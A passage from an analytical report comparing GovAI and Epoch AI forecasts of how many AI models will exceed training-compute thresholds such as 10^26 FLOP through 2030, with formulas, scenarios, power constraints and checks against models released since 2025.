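The interval is widest, relative to the median, at the highest threshold. Models above 10^27 appear only in the last few years of the forecast, and a small change in the size of the largest run can determine whether a year has any. The count above 10^25 depends less on any single year because models have had longer to accumulate.

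*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose requiring a licence above the lowest of these thresholds and banning models above the highest. If developers built models as though no treaty existed, about 165 models would be above the licence threshold by the end of 2028, and about 27 of them would also be above the ban threshold.

More models also cross a fixed threshold each year than in the year before, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes as superlinear growth. Kumar and Manning add that the growth is slower than exponential. The formula explains both findings. If the largest run grows 4.1 times a year and the share stays at 0.158, the number of new models rises by ln(4.1) / 0.158, or about nine, each year. The next table applies the formula to every year, using the recorded figures for 2023 and assuming that the largest run then grows steadily to 2×10^28 FLOP in 2028.

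| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New above 10^25 | New above 10^26 | New above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7.1×10^25 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.9×10^26 | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 2026 | 1.2×10^27 | 30 | 16 | 1 |
| 2027 | 4.9×10^27 | 39 | 25 | 10 |
| 2028 | 2.0×10^28 | 48 | 34 | 19 |
| Total, before rounding | | 156 | 81 | 30 |
| Kumar and Manning's median | | 165 | 81 | 27 |

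The totals are within about 11% of Kumar and Manning's medians at all three thresholds, so the formula is a fair substitute for the full method near the middle of the forecast. It doesn't reproduce their intervals, which also reflect uncertainty about the inputs and the randomness of the draws.

The table also shows why a higher fixed threshold only delays growth in the yearly count of models. Raising the threshold tenfold removes about 15 models a year (ln(10) / 0.158), however large the frontier becomes. The same calculation explains why Kumar and Manning find a stable 14 to 16 models a year above a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. With a fixed threshold, the yearly count keeps rising because the frontier moves further above it.

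### The test on 2020 to 2023

Kumar and Manning tested their method by retrodiction, applying it to 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the models on record. They had already fitted the allocation rule to models from 2017 to 2023, which includes all four test years. A good match would therefore show that the rule summarizes those years reasonably well and that the sampling step works properly, but it would be weak evidence about whether developers will still divide their compute in the same way in 2028.

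Epoch AI put its own forecast to a harder test. It fitted the trend only to data up to 2022, then predicted the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average across the four highest thresholds.

The 2020 to 2023 test is also limited at high thresholds. It includes no models above 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, because the first model on record above 10^26 was Grok-3, released in February 2025. It includes only a handful above 10^25, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, all from 2023.

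The results at 10^24 FLOP are therefore the most useful. In 2023 this threshold was one-fiftieth of the compute used in the largest training run, and one-fiftieth of a 2×10^28 FLOP run in 2028 would be 4×10^26 FLOP. A method that miscounts models above 10^24 FLOP in 2023 could make a similar mistake between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP in 2028.

The approximation formula undercounts models within one order of magnitude of the largest run in 2023. With the recorded largest model share of 37%, it gives about 6, but there were 11 on record, all above 5×10^24 FLOP. It gives about 11 models for the whole range above 10^24 FLOP, which is probably also too low, because that range includes those 11 and any models between 10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP.

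The formula gives too few models because developers didn't spread their compute as evenly in 2023 as the rule implies. The largest run used 5×10^25 of the year's 1.35×10^26 FLOP, which left at most 8.5×10^25 for the other ten models in the top order of magnitude. Those ten averaged no more than 8.5×10^24 FLOP each, not far above the lower end of the range, whereas the rule implies an average of about 2×10^25. There were a few very large models and many much smaller ones, and the formula replaces the smaller ones with fewer, larger models.

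The 2023 miss does not show that the full forecast is too low. The forecast's median is consistent with a largest model share of 0.158, less than half the 2023 share. With that share, the formula would give about 15 models for 2023. The recorded count of 11 lies between 6 and 15, and the true count may be higher because the 2023 record is incomplete.

### Which inputs matter most

The formula would give the right answer for 2023 if the largest training run's share of that year's training compute were about 0.21. Two other figures also suggest a share of around one fifth. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all training runs in a year together use about five times as much compute as the largest one. Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, would be about 20% of the 2.3×10^27 FLOP projected for all training in 2025 if training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. None of these three estimates of the share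 is a direct measurement, and the 2025 total is itself a projection, but together they suggest that the median forecast is slightly too high at thresholds well below the frontier. With a share of 20% in 2028 and the same training total, the formula gives about 28 new models above 10^26 FLOP instead of 34.

Epoch AI has more recent data to compare with the forecast's assumed growth in compute. According to its *Trends in AI* dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic would grow about 4-fold that year, faster than that of the industry as a whole.

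The next table applies each growth rate to all five years from 2023 to 2028. It fixes the largest model share at 0.158 and sets the largest run to 2×10^28 FLOP when growth is 4.1.

| Growth per year | What the rate describes | Largest run in 2028 (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | World stock of AI compute (Dean) | 1.0×10^27 | 15 |
| 2.5 | Computing power of chips sold each quarter (Epoch AI) | 1.7×10^27 | 18 |
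| 3.4 | Compute of the leading AI company (Dean) | 7.8×10^27 | 28 |
| 4.1 | Kumar and Manning's average | 2.0×10^28 | 34 |
| 5 | Training compute of frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5.4×10^28 | 40 |
| 6.3 | Kumar and Manning's higher rate | 1.7×10^29 | 47 |

The largest run varies by a factor of 170 between the first and last rows, but the number of new models varies only by a factor of about three. Growth enters the formula through a logarithm, so errors in the growth estimate have less effect on the count. The choice between the world's growth rate and a leading company's still halves or doubles the yearly count.

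Kumar and Manning's growth rate of 4.1 fits the leading companies but is too high for the world as a whole. The right rate depends on which developers train the models above the threshold. The leading companies train most models near the frontier, so 4.1 is reasonable for thresholds there. Many models far below the frontier come from smaller developers, whose compute has probably grown more slowly. If the leaders continue to pull ahead, the largest run will also take a bigger share of all training compute, which further lowers the number of models above the threshold.

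Dean forecast that post-training would take 60% of OpenAI's training compute in 2026 and at least 90% in 2027, with no large pre-training runs that year. If he is right, a method that assumes the whole training budget goes to new models would count base models that nobody trains. The extra post-training would add to the count only under a rule that counts tuned versions or post-training runs separately.

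The intervals may not cover errors in the rule for dividing compute among models. They reflect different values of k, but every value between 0.9 and 1.1 assigns most of the compute to models within an order of magnitude of the largest run. The fitting period ended in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. If developers now put more of their compute into many medium-sized models, or into a single giant one, the true count could lie outside the interval.

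### Extending the forecast to 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The formula gives about 27 new models above that threshold in 2024, 36 in 2025 and 63 in 2028. Including the 11 from 2023, the total would be about 235 by the end of 2028.

Counts of existing models suggest that this forecast is too low. The formula gives about 55 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, while Epoch AI's counts at the neighbouring thresholds imply just over 100. The gap is much smaller at 10^25 FLOP, where the formula gives 27 models and Epoch AI lists 33. The larger gap at 10^24 fits the pattern of 2023, when developers trained more of the smaller models than the formula predicts. If the formula keeps missing about half of the models above 10^24 FLOP, there would be over 400 by the end of 2028.

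## The Epoch AI forecast to 2030

A month after the GovAI forecast appeared, Epoch AI published a forecast to 2030, with a median of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of that year. The GovAI forecast, by Kumar and Manning, has a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning start with a total amount of compute and draw models until it is used up. Epoch AI instead projects the size of the largest run and the number of models released each year, then draws a size for each model from a historical pattern. This method does not limit total compute, so Epoch AI had to check separately whether the world could supply enough electricity for all the runs.

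The forecast counts only notable models that come from a new training run and whose compute outsiders can estimate, so it has the same gaps as Epoch AI's database. Three of its six inputs determine the size of the largest run each year, and the other three determine how many models there are and how far they fall behind the largest.

### The size of the largest run

The largest run in a year is a product of three numbers:

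largest run (FLOP) = cost of the cluster × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

The cost is the purchase price of the cluster's chips, servers, switches and cables. Epoch AI starts from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, roughly what the leading AI supercomputers cost then. The first phase of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where the company trained Grok-3, cost an estimated $4 billion.

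Epoch AI's forecast of speed per dollar starts with Nvidia's H100 chip in July 2023. Nvidia had launched the chip ten months earlier, but models trained on a new chip take about that long to appear. Including its share of the server and network, an H100 cost $24,000 to $48,000. Its peak speed is between 9.9×10^14 and 2.0×10^15 FLOP per second, depending on the number format, and Epoch AI assumes that developers achieve 20% to 60% of the peak. The forecast's initial training run lasts 100 days, in line with GPT-4 and Grok-3.

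The next table shows the calculation for the start of 2025, using values from the middle of these ranges: $34,000 per chip and an achieved speed of 4.95×10^14 FLOP per second, which is half the 16-bit peak.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | $3 billion / $34,000 | 88,000 |
| Speed of the cluster | 88,000 × 4.95×10^14 | 4.4×10^19 FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days × 86,400 seconds | 8.6×10^6 seconds |
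| Largest run | speed × length | 3.8×10^26 FLOP |

These are July 2023 prices. Epoch AI expects speed per dollar to improve 1.3-fold a year, because chips get about 1.4 times faster while their price rises by up to 20%. Eighteen months of improvement raises the result about 1.5-fold, to 5.6×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's separate estimate for Grok-3, 4.6×10^26, lies between the results before and after this adjustment. The match confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence for the forecast, because the starting values are partly based on Grok-3.

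For each year of the forecast, Epoch AI multiplies the cost by about 3, speed per dollar by 1.3 and the length of the run by 1.13. Together these make the largest run about 4.4 times bigger, or 2.5×10^27 FLOP at the start of 2026, on a $9 billion cluster running for 113 days. Training compute has historically grown 4.6 times a year, and the two rates differ only because of rounding, since Epoch AI calculated the growth in cost by dividing 4.6 by the other two rates. The median scenario therefore continues the compute trend by construction, and the breakdown into cost, chips and time mainly helps to judge whether the trend is affordable. Epoch AI has since measured 5-fold annual growth for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, which is consistent with 4.6.

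Run length matters least of the three factors. At the low end, Epoch AI keeps it at 100 days because competition pushes developers to release models often. At the high end, it grows by 31% a year at first and levels off at about nine months, the longest run that makes sense for a developer seeking the most performance per dollar. The median reaches about six months in 2030.

The cost figures are inconsistent. If the cost of a $3 billion cluster tripled every year, it would reach about $730 billion after five years, but the median scenario has a $200 billion cluster in 2030. Cost would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year to reach $200 billion, and the largest run would then grow 3.4-fold a year and reach about 2.6×10^29 FLOP. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year for all five years, it would be more than four times bigger than that.

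Other data fit the lower rate over the longer term and the higher rate recently. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025, and that on this trend the largest one in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending also pays for research and for answering customers' requests, so the cost of the biggest training cluster could be growing more slowly.

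### How many models, and how far behind the largest

Epoch AI next projects the number of notable models released each year. The number with a compute estimate has grown by 18% a year since 2010, and continuing that growth gives 162 models in 2030. Elsewhere in the report, Epoch AI applies the same growth rate to 61 models in 2025 and gets 140, so 162 may be somewhat high.

The trend is hard to read because the recorded number has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks the fall is mostly due to a delay in the data. Small models may need years to collect enough citations to qualify as notable, and leading companies now publish fewer of the details that outsiders need for an estimate. A copy of the database from a year earlier also showed a decline, but one that began in an earlier year, as expected if researchers keep adding older models. Part of the decline could still be real.

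The forecast also depends on the number of models near the frontier, which Epoch AI defines as those with more than 10% of the compute of the largest run so far. There have typically been about three a year. The count has grown by 11% a year since 2010, but the trend is weak.

The last input is the spread of compute across all the other models. Epoch AI took the notable models from 2010 to 2024, removed the upward trend in compute, and rescaled the results so that the largest run equals 1. A few models are close to 1, and many are hundreds or thousands of times smaller. Epoch AI then adjusted this spread to put the right number of models above 0.1 while keeping the total the same. In the median scenario for 2030, 11 of the 162 models (7%) are above 0.1.

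To simulate 2030, the forecasters draw 162 fractions at random from the reshaped spread and multiply each one by the size of the largest run. If that run uses 2.6×10^29 FLOP, draws of 0.3, 0.002 and 0.0001 would give models with 7.8×10^28, 5.2×10^26 and 2.6×10^25 FLOP. The first two exceed 10^26, while the third exceeds only 10^25. With a largest run of that size, a model needs only about 0.04% of the run's compute to pass 10^26.

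### The three scenarios

Epoch AI's conservative, median and aggressive scenarios differ in three inputs but use the same hardware, run length and historical spread. In the next table, the row for the largest run extends the 2025 calculation using each scenario's cluster cost. The other rows are Epoch AI's own figures.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
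| Notable models a year in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | 3.8×10^28 | 2.6×10^29 | 1.3×10^30 |
| Stock above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Year by which a model exceeds 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints. Companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop scaling up, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. The $30 billion figure is low even for this scenario, because when Epoch AI was writing, a cluster of 400,000 Nvidia chips that it calculated would cost about $17 billion was under construction for mid-2026. The number of notable models grows by only three or four a year in this scenario. Linear growth like this fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth, but exponential growth fits better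 if the data start in 2000.

In the median scenario, the trends continue until 2030, supported by company revenues that were growing about as fast as investment. Shortages of electricity and chip-making capacity then slow investment growth to 20% a year.

In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy and pay for a $1 trillion cluster, and many companies train models close to the largest size. Epoch AI assumes in this scenario that the decline in recorded models since 2021 is entirely a data problem, so it projects that the 25% annual growth seen from 2010 to 2021 will continue. It sets the share of notable models that are near the frontier at 18%, mainly to match a July 2024 forecast by its own staff, whose average 90th-percentile estimate was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

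Epoch AI describes the outer scenarios as plausible extremes and gives no probability for either. It combined low investment with high concentration to get the lowest count, but acknowledges that the two need not occur together. In March 2025 it asked 13 staff members to forecast investment in 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027, and it chose scenarios that roughly matched their average answers. Because the staff were judging their own organisation's trends, this was more a test of consistency than independent evidence.

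The aggressive scenario has almost nine times as many models above 10^26 as the conservative one. The growth rates imply totals of about 290, 510 and 830 notable models for 2025 to 2029 in the conservative, middle and aggressive scenarios. The stocks above 10^26 are 21%, 46% and 63% of these totals. The ninefold difference therefore comes about equally from the number of models released and from their size, each contributing a factor of about three.

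### The median path

The median stock above 10^26 FLOP grows quickly from almost nothing.

| Start of year | Median stock above 10^26 | New models since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 10 | |
| 2027 | about 30 | 20 |
| 2028 | about 80 | 50 |
| 2030 | 235 | 155 over two years, or 78 a year |

The forecast stock of models above 10^26 FLOP triples in 2026 and grows by about 70% a year in 2028 and 2029, with more models added each year than the year before. If annual releases of notable models grow by 18% a year to reach 162 in 2030, developers will release about 250 in 2028 and 2029 together, and roughly 60% of those will exceed 10^26 FLOP. In early 2025, only Grok-3 had passed that threshold.

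The conservative and aggressive counts for the start of 2027 are about 10 and 80. Epoch AI's 80% confidence intervals around each scenario cover only the uncertainty in hardware, run length and the spread of compute, not in investment or the number of models. The interval around the median is therefore too narrow to serve as a range for the whole forecast.

Models above 10^27 FLOP first appear one year after those above 10^26, and there are more than 100 by 2030. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both ban runs that large. A ban that stopped at most one or two planned runs in its first year could stop dozens a year by the end of the decade.

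Epoch AI gives the date of the first model above 10^28 FLOP in each scenario but no median count of models above that threshold. The number of models near the frontier allows a rough estimate. If the largest run grows steadily to 2.6×10^29 FLOP, a tenth of the largest run will be about 10^28 FLOP in mid-2029, so the 10 or so models near the frontier that year would all be close to or above the threshold. Adding perhaps five models from 2028 and one from 2027 gives a total of 15 to 20 by the start of 2030.

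Epoch AI plots curves for 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP without stating the values. In the median scenario, the stock above 10^25 must be at least 235, because 235 models exceed 10^26. It cannot be much more than 500, the sum of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed in June 2025 and every notable model released from then until 2030. If three quarters of the later models exceeded 10^25, the stock would be about 390. That share is a guess, but it is consistent with the 60% that exceed 10^26 in the last two years of the forecast.

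Counting only notable models understates the total above 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's count was low by a factor of four in 2025 at a threshold nearly four orders of magnitude below the largest training run, and 10^24 would be more than five orders below the largest run by 2030. Nearly all of the roughly 470 notable models released between mid-2025 and 2030 could exceed 10^24, and multiplying by four would bring the total to nearly 2,000. The 10^24 ban threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues would affect several times as many models in 2030 as the median count at 10^26 suggests.

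The same problem affects the count above 10^26 by 2030, when the largest run would be 2,600 times that threshold. The forecast of 235 models is therefore best read as a low estimate of all models above 10^26 in 2030, even if every input is right.

### Which inputs matter, and when

Epoch AI tested how much each input affects the forecast by moving it from its lowest to its highest value, with the others fixed, and recording the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

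At first, the number of models near the frontier affects the count most. When the largest run uses 5.6×10^26 FLOP, a model needs at least 18% of that compute to pass 10^26. Every model above the threshold is then near the frontier by definition, so the count depends almost entirely on whether there are 3 or 15 such models. By 2030, the 10^26 threshold is far below the frontier. Raising the number of models near the frontier then mostly enlarges models that had already passed 10^26, so the count hardly changes.

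The total number of models released matters more over the same period. When the average model uses 10^26 FLOP, doubling the number of releases roughly doubles the number above the threshold. If 60% of new models exceed it, 68 releases a year add about 40 models to the total above the threshold, and 310 add about 190.

The forecast depends on the historical spread of compute, whose shape has differed a good deal from year to year. Using the spread from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the forecast by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI kept the spread fixed across its scenarios and varied investment because investment is a single number that people can interpret, although varying it had less effect. The headline range of 61 to 528 therefore leaves out one of the larger sources of error.

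Hardware and the length of the training run make little difference to the forecast. Epoch AI explains that its uncertainty about them spans a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030. But its published investment scenarios span only a factor of 33, from $30 billion to $1 trillion, so hardware and run length may deserve slightly more weight than this comparison suggests. Investment matters more at higher thresholds, where a small change in the largest run can decide whether any model crosses, so the three scenarios differ widely on when the first model exceeds 10^28 FLOP.

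To forecast the count over the first year or two, negotiators would need to know how many companies can afford a training run close in size to the largest one. The count at the end of the decade depends far more on how many organisations release notable models at all, and news about the biggest data centres does little to help predict that.

### Tests against past data

Epoch AI tested its method by predicting the new models of 2024 from data up to 2022, only two years ahead, with an average error of 5 models. When it repeated the test with data up to 2019, before GPT-3 existed, the average error rose to 8.5.

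An average error of 5 models is small compared with the 50 new models forecast above 10^26 FLOP for 2027, but it is a quarter of the 20 forecast for 2026. Errors in the yearly counts of new models can also add up in the cumulative total. If the forecast were off by 8.5 models in the same direction every year from 2025 to 2029, the 2030 total would be off by about 43, or 18% of the median. The errors could also grow as the yearly counts rise.

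The tests don't check the investment scenarios. For past years, Epoch AI extended the growth in training compute directly instead of calculating it from cluster costs, chip prices and run lengths. The results therefore support the assumption of a steady compute trend and the method of drawing models, but they don't show whether anyone will build a $200 billion cluster. Both tests also predicted the same year, 2024, for which the record was still incomplete in May 2025.

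### The electricity check

The scenarios set the size of the largest run, but in the median scenario that run uses only about a fifth of the year's training compute. To check whether the resources could exist, Epoch AI added up the projected FLOP for each year and calculated how many of the best available chips could perform that many in a full year of use. It then multiplied the number of chips by the cost per chip and, separately, by the power consumption per chip.

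In the first draft of the scenarios, the largest cluster in 2030 cost about $300 billion in the median case and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI found that both required too much electricity. In the aggressive case, training alone needed more power than a high estimate of the power needed for all uses of AI in 2030. Epoch AI reduced the cluster costs to $200 billion and $1 trillion, which gave the following power requirements.

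| Electricity for training notable models | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Median scenario | 1 GW | about 50 GW |
| Aggressive scenario | about 5 GW | about 700 GW |

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 11 GW in 2024. Epoch AI expects about 100 GW by 2030, half of it in the United States. The 50 GW in the median scenario, roughly Pennsylvania's summer generating capacity, would be half of the 100 GW. Epoch AI considers this feasible because, according to an earlier analysis, training and everyday use would each take about half of AI computing.

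That conclusion is generous, because the 50 GW covers only the final training runs of notable models, and such runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If that fraction held in 2030, developers would need far more electricity for research than the whole industry is likely to have. The fraction may rise as runs get bigger, but the median scenario probably still overestimates how large the models will be.

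Overestimating the size of training runs has a proportionally smaller effect on the number of models counted. If every run were ten times smaller than in the median scenario, the stock of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would equal the median stock above 10^27, which is still more than 100. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the power limit would affect later years more than early ones. Similarly, the cut from $300 billion to $200 billion made runs in 2030 a third smaller but only slightly reduced the number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

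The aggressive scenario does much worse on this check. Epoch AI cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that forecasts total AI power demand of between 45 and 327 GW in 2030. Epoch AI later gives about 700 GW as the highest estimate in the same report. Even 700 GW would leave no power for research or for serving customers. The hardware would cost up to $13 trillion, almost half of annual US economic output. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely, and the 528 models it produces belong at the upper extreme of any planning range.

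### Developments outside the forecast

Epoch AI assumes that developers will keep using compute in familiar ways. It does not predict how using more compute to answer each question will affect the size of training runs. It also leaves out better algorithms, which could encourage investment by making the next model more valuable, or discourage it if capabilities reached a plateau. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The forecast leaves out wars and natural disasters as well. A shortage of training data would lower the counts too, but Epoch AI expects electricity and chip production to become limits first.

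Epoch AI's forecast counts the models that developers would train if no rule changed their plans, so its most important omission for a treaty is the effect of regulation. Under a licensing treaty, some developers would keep their training runs just below the threshold. A company planning a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP could cut it to 9.9×10^25 and lose little performance. In the median scenario, roughly 130 models fall between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP by 2030. If their sizes were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about 13 would be less than 25% above 10^26 and easy to reduce in this way.

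A treaty could also raise the count before it took effect, because developers who expected a ban would have a reason to finish large runs early. Once the ban was in force, the only new models above its threshold would be those with exemptions and those trained in secret. The forecast would then give a rough estimate of how many runs the ban had prevented, but nobody could check that estimate against the record.

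## The two forecasts compared with each other and with releases since mid-2025

No treaty has yet changed what developers train, so models released since mid-2025 can be used to test both forecasts. The best threshold to use is 10^26 FLOP, because both groups published medians for it on matching dates. Kumar and Manning's counts are for the end of each year, and Epoch AI's are for the start of the next.

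| Date | Kumar and Manning's median | Epoch AI's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 24 (90% interval 12 to 38) | about 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| End of 2027 | 47 | about 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) | about 137 |

The 137 is an interpolation that assumes Epoch AI's count grows by the same percentage each year from 80 at the start of 2028 to 235 at the start of 2030.

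The medians for the end of 2026 are close, but Kumar and Manning's interval contains 90% of their simulated outcomes, while Epoch AI's range runs between two scenarios and has no stated probability. A final count of 50 would fall outside Kumar and Manning's interval but within Epoch AI's range, and a count of 8 would fall outside both.

### Why the medians separate in 2027

Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 23 new models crossing 10^26 FLOP during 2027, while Epoch AI's has 50. Part of the difference comes from the size of the largest run. At Epoch AI's growth rate, it reaches about 1.1×10^28 FLOP at the start of 2027, while the formula that approximates Kumar and Manning's medians has 4.9×10^27 for that year. In that formula, though, doubling the largest run adds only about four models a year, and even a tenfold increase adds 15, a little over half of the gap.

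The rest comes from the smaller models. Kumar and Manning fix a total amount of compute and allocate only about 10% of it to models that use less than a tenth as much as the largest run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all of a year's runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest, so a largest run of 1.1×10^28 FLOP implies a total of 5.5×10^28. Kumar and Manning's rule would give models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP about 8% of that total, enough for some 12 models.

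Epoch AI sets no such budget and samples sizes for about 99 notable models in 2027. If its counts above 10^27 FLOP trail those above 10^26 by a year, about 30 of the 50 new models would fall between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. They would use about a fifth of the year's training compute, which is feasible but far more than Kumar and Manning's rule allows.

In 2023 developers trained more small models than Kumar and Manning's rule implies, which favours the higher forecast. Support for the lower forecast comes from the number of notable models, which has stopped growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which takes its model counts from Epoch AI's database, lists 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. At Epoch AI's long-run trend for notable base models, 12% a year, the total would have risen by a quarter over those two years, but it fell by a fifth. Later additions to the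 database will probably undo part of this fall, since the Stanford figures date from February 2026. Even a flat total would remove much of the growth that lifts Epoch AI's median above Kumar and Manning's.

Both groups also took their spread of model sizes from Epoch AI's database, so their agreement for 2026 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts. If the database omits many closed models or overstates the compute of GPT-4, both forecasts share the error. When Epoch AI published its forecast, it also knew of one other detailed analysis, released about a month earlier.

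### Models known or presumed to exceed 10^26 FLOP

As of late November 2026, the newest public count of models above 10^25 FLOP is still Epoch AI's June 2025 list of 33. Two models on that list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The table below adds later models for which some public evidence exists.

| Model | Developer | Evidence on training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26, high-precision estimate | Yes |
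| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5×10^26 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26, speculative; probably 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 | Uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4×10^25, low-precision estimate | Probably not |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Press report of chip numbers and training time | Presumed |
| Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No estimate | Possible |
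| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Anthropic | At most 10^26, by Anthropic's account | No |

In September 2026, more than a year after xAI released Grok 4, Epoch AI still named that model's training run as the largest known. If xAI made Grok 4 by training Grok 3 further, the two would count as one base model.

No public FLOP estimate is known for any closed frontier model released in 2026 up to October. The nearest substitute is Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), which reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released that September, on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. If those chips were as fast as an H100 and achieved between 20% and 60% of their peak speed, the run used between 1.5×10^26 and 6.2×10^26 FLOP. Chips 2.5 times as fast would raise the range to between 4×10^26 and 1.5×10^27 FLOP.

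Astra is therefore very likely above 10^26, if the report is right about the number of chips and days. Infobae's cost figure of $500 million to $1 billion doesn't independently confirm this, because it comes from multiplying the same chips and days by an hourly rental price.

By contrast, Anthropic stated in late 2026 that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and in many cases considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, but is consistent with a higher total for Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5.

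Anthropic's figure is self-reported and reached the discussion second-hand, but it should lower compute estimates based on a model's quality and its developer's wealth. Epoch AI, for example, placed Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26 FLOP partly because the model was larger than its predecessors and might match the scale of Grok-3. If stronger Claude models from the following year mostly stayed at or below 10^26, Opus 4 may well belong below the threshold too. A licence requirement at 10^26 FLOP would also have missed most Claude models released in 2026. backslashN took this as bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

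### How developers changed their use of compute

For the start of 2026, Epoch AI forecast about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP, and the approximation formula for Kumar and Manning's forecast gives 7. The record includes two such models, or three if Claude Opus 4 is counted. Missing data accounts for some of the difference, but developers also trained fewer very large base models in 2025 than the earlier trend suggested.

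Epoch AI argued in a 2025 article, listed in the references of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 and that GPT-6 would probably reverse this. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 6.4×10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, probably did not add to the count of models above 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI has since released data that fit this account. Its November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91.

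In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi finds little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Stanford HAI counts 19 notable OpenAI models in 2025, more than for any other organisation, but if he is right, few of them can have come from a much larger pre-training run.

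Such a shift lowers the number of base models above a threshold without lowering total compute. It is consistent with Dean's forecast that post-training would take most of OpenAI's training compute in 2026, though the perplexity data do not measure post-training's share.

Pre-training progress has since resumed. thezvi dates the change to GPT-5.3 and describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. OpenAI attributes its steep gains in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. This makes Dean's other prediction, that OpenAI would do no large pre-training runs in 2027, look doubtful. The count above 10^26 may catch up somewhat, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better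 methods.

### Current growth in compute

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, the largest run would have risen from Grok 4's level in July 2025 to about 3.3×10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The growth interval gives a range of 2.5×10^27 to 4.0×10^27. The compute implied by the reported hardware for GPT-6 Astra falls short of that level even under the generous assumptions above.

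The fivefold rate may describe only an earlier period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. An unannounced run or a model of undisclosed size could also lie on the trend. Growth could speed up again too. Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next training effort to use 400,000 chips, four times as many as Astra, but gives no date for it.

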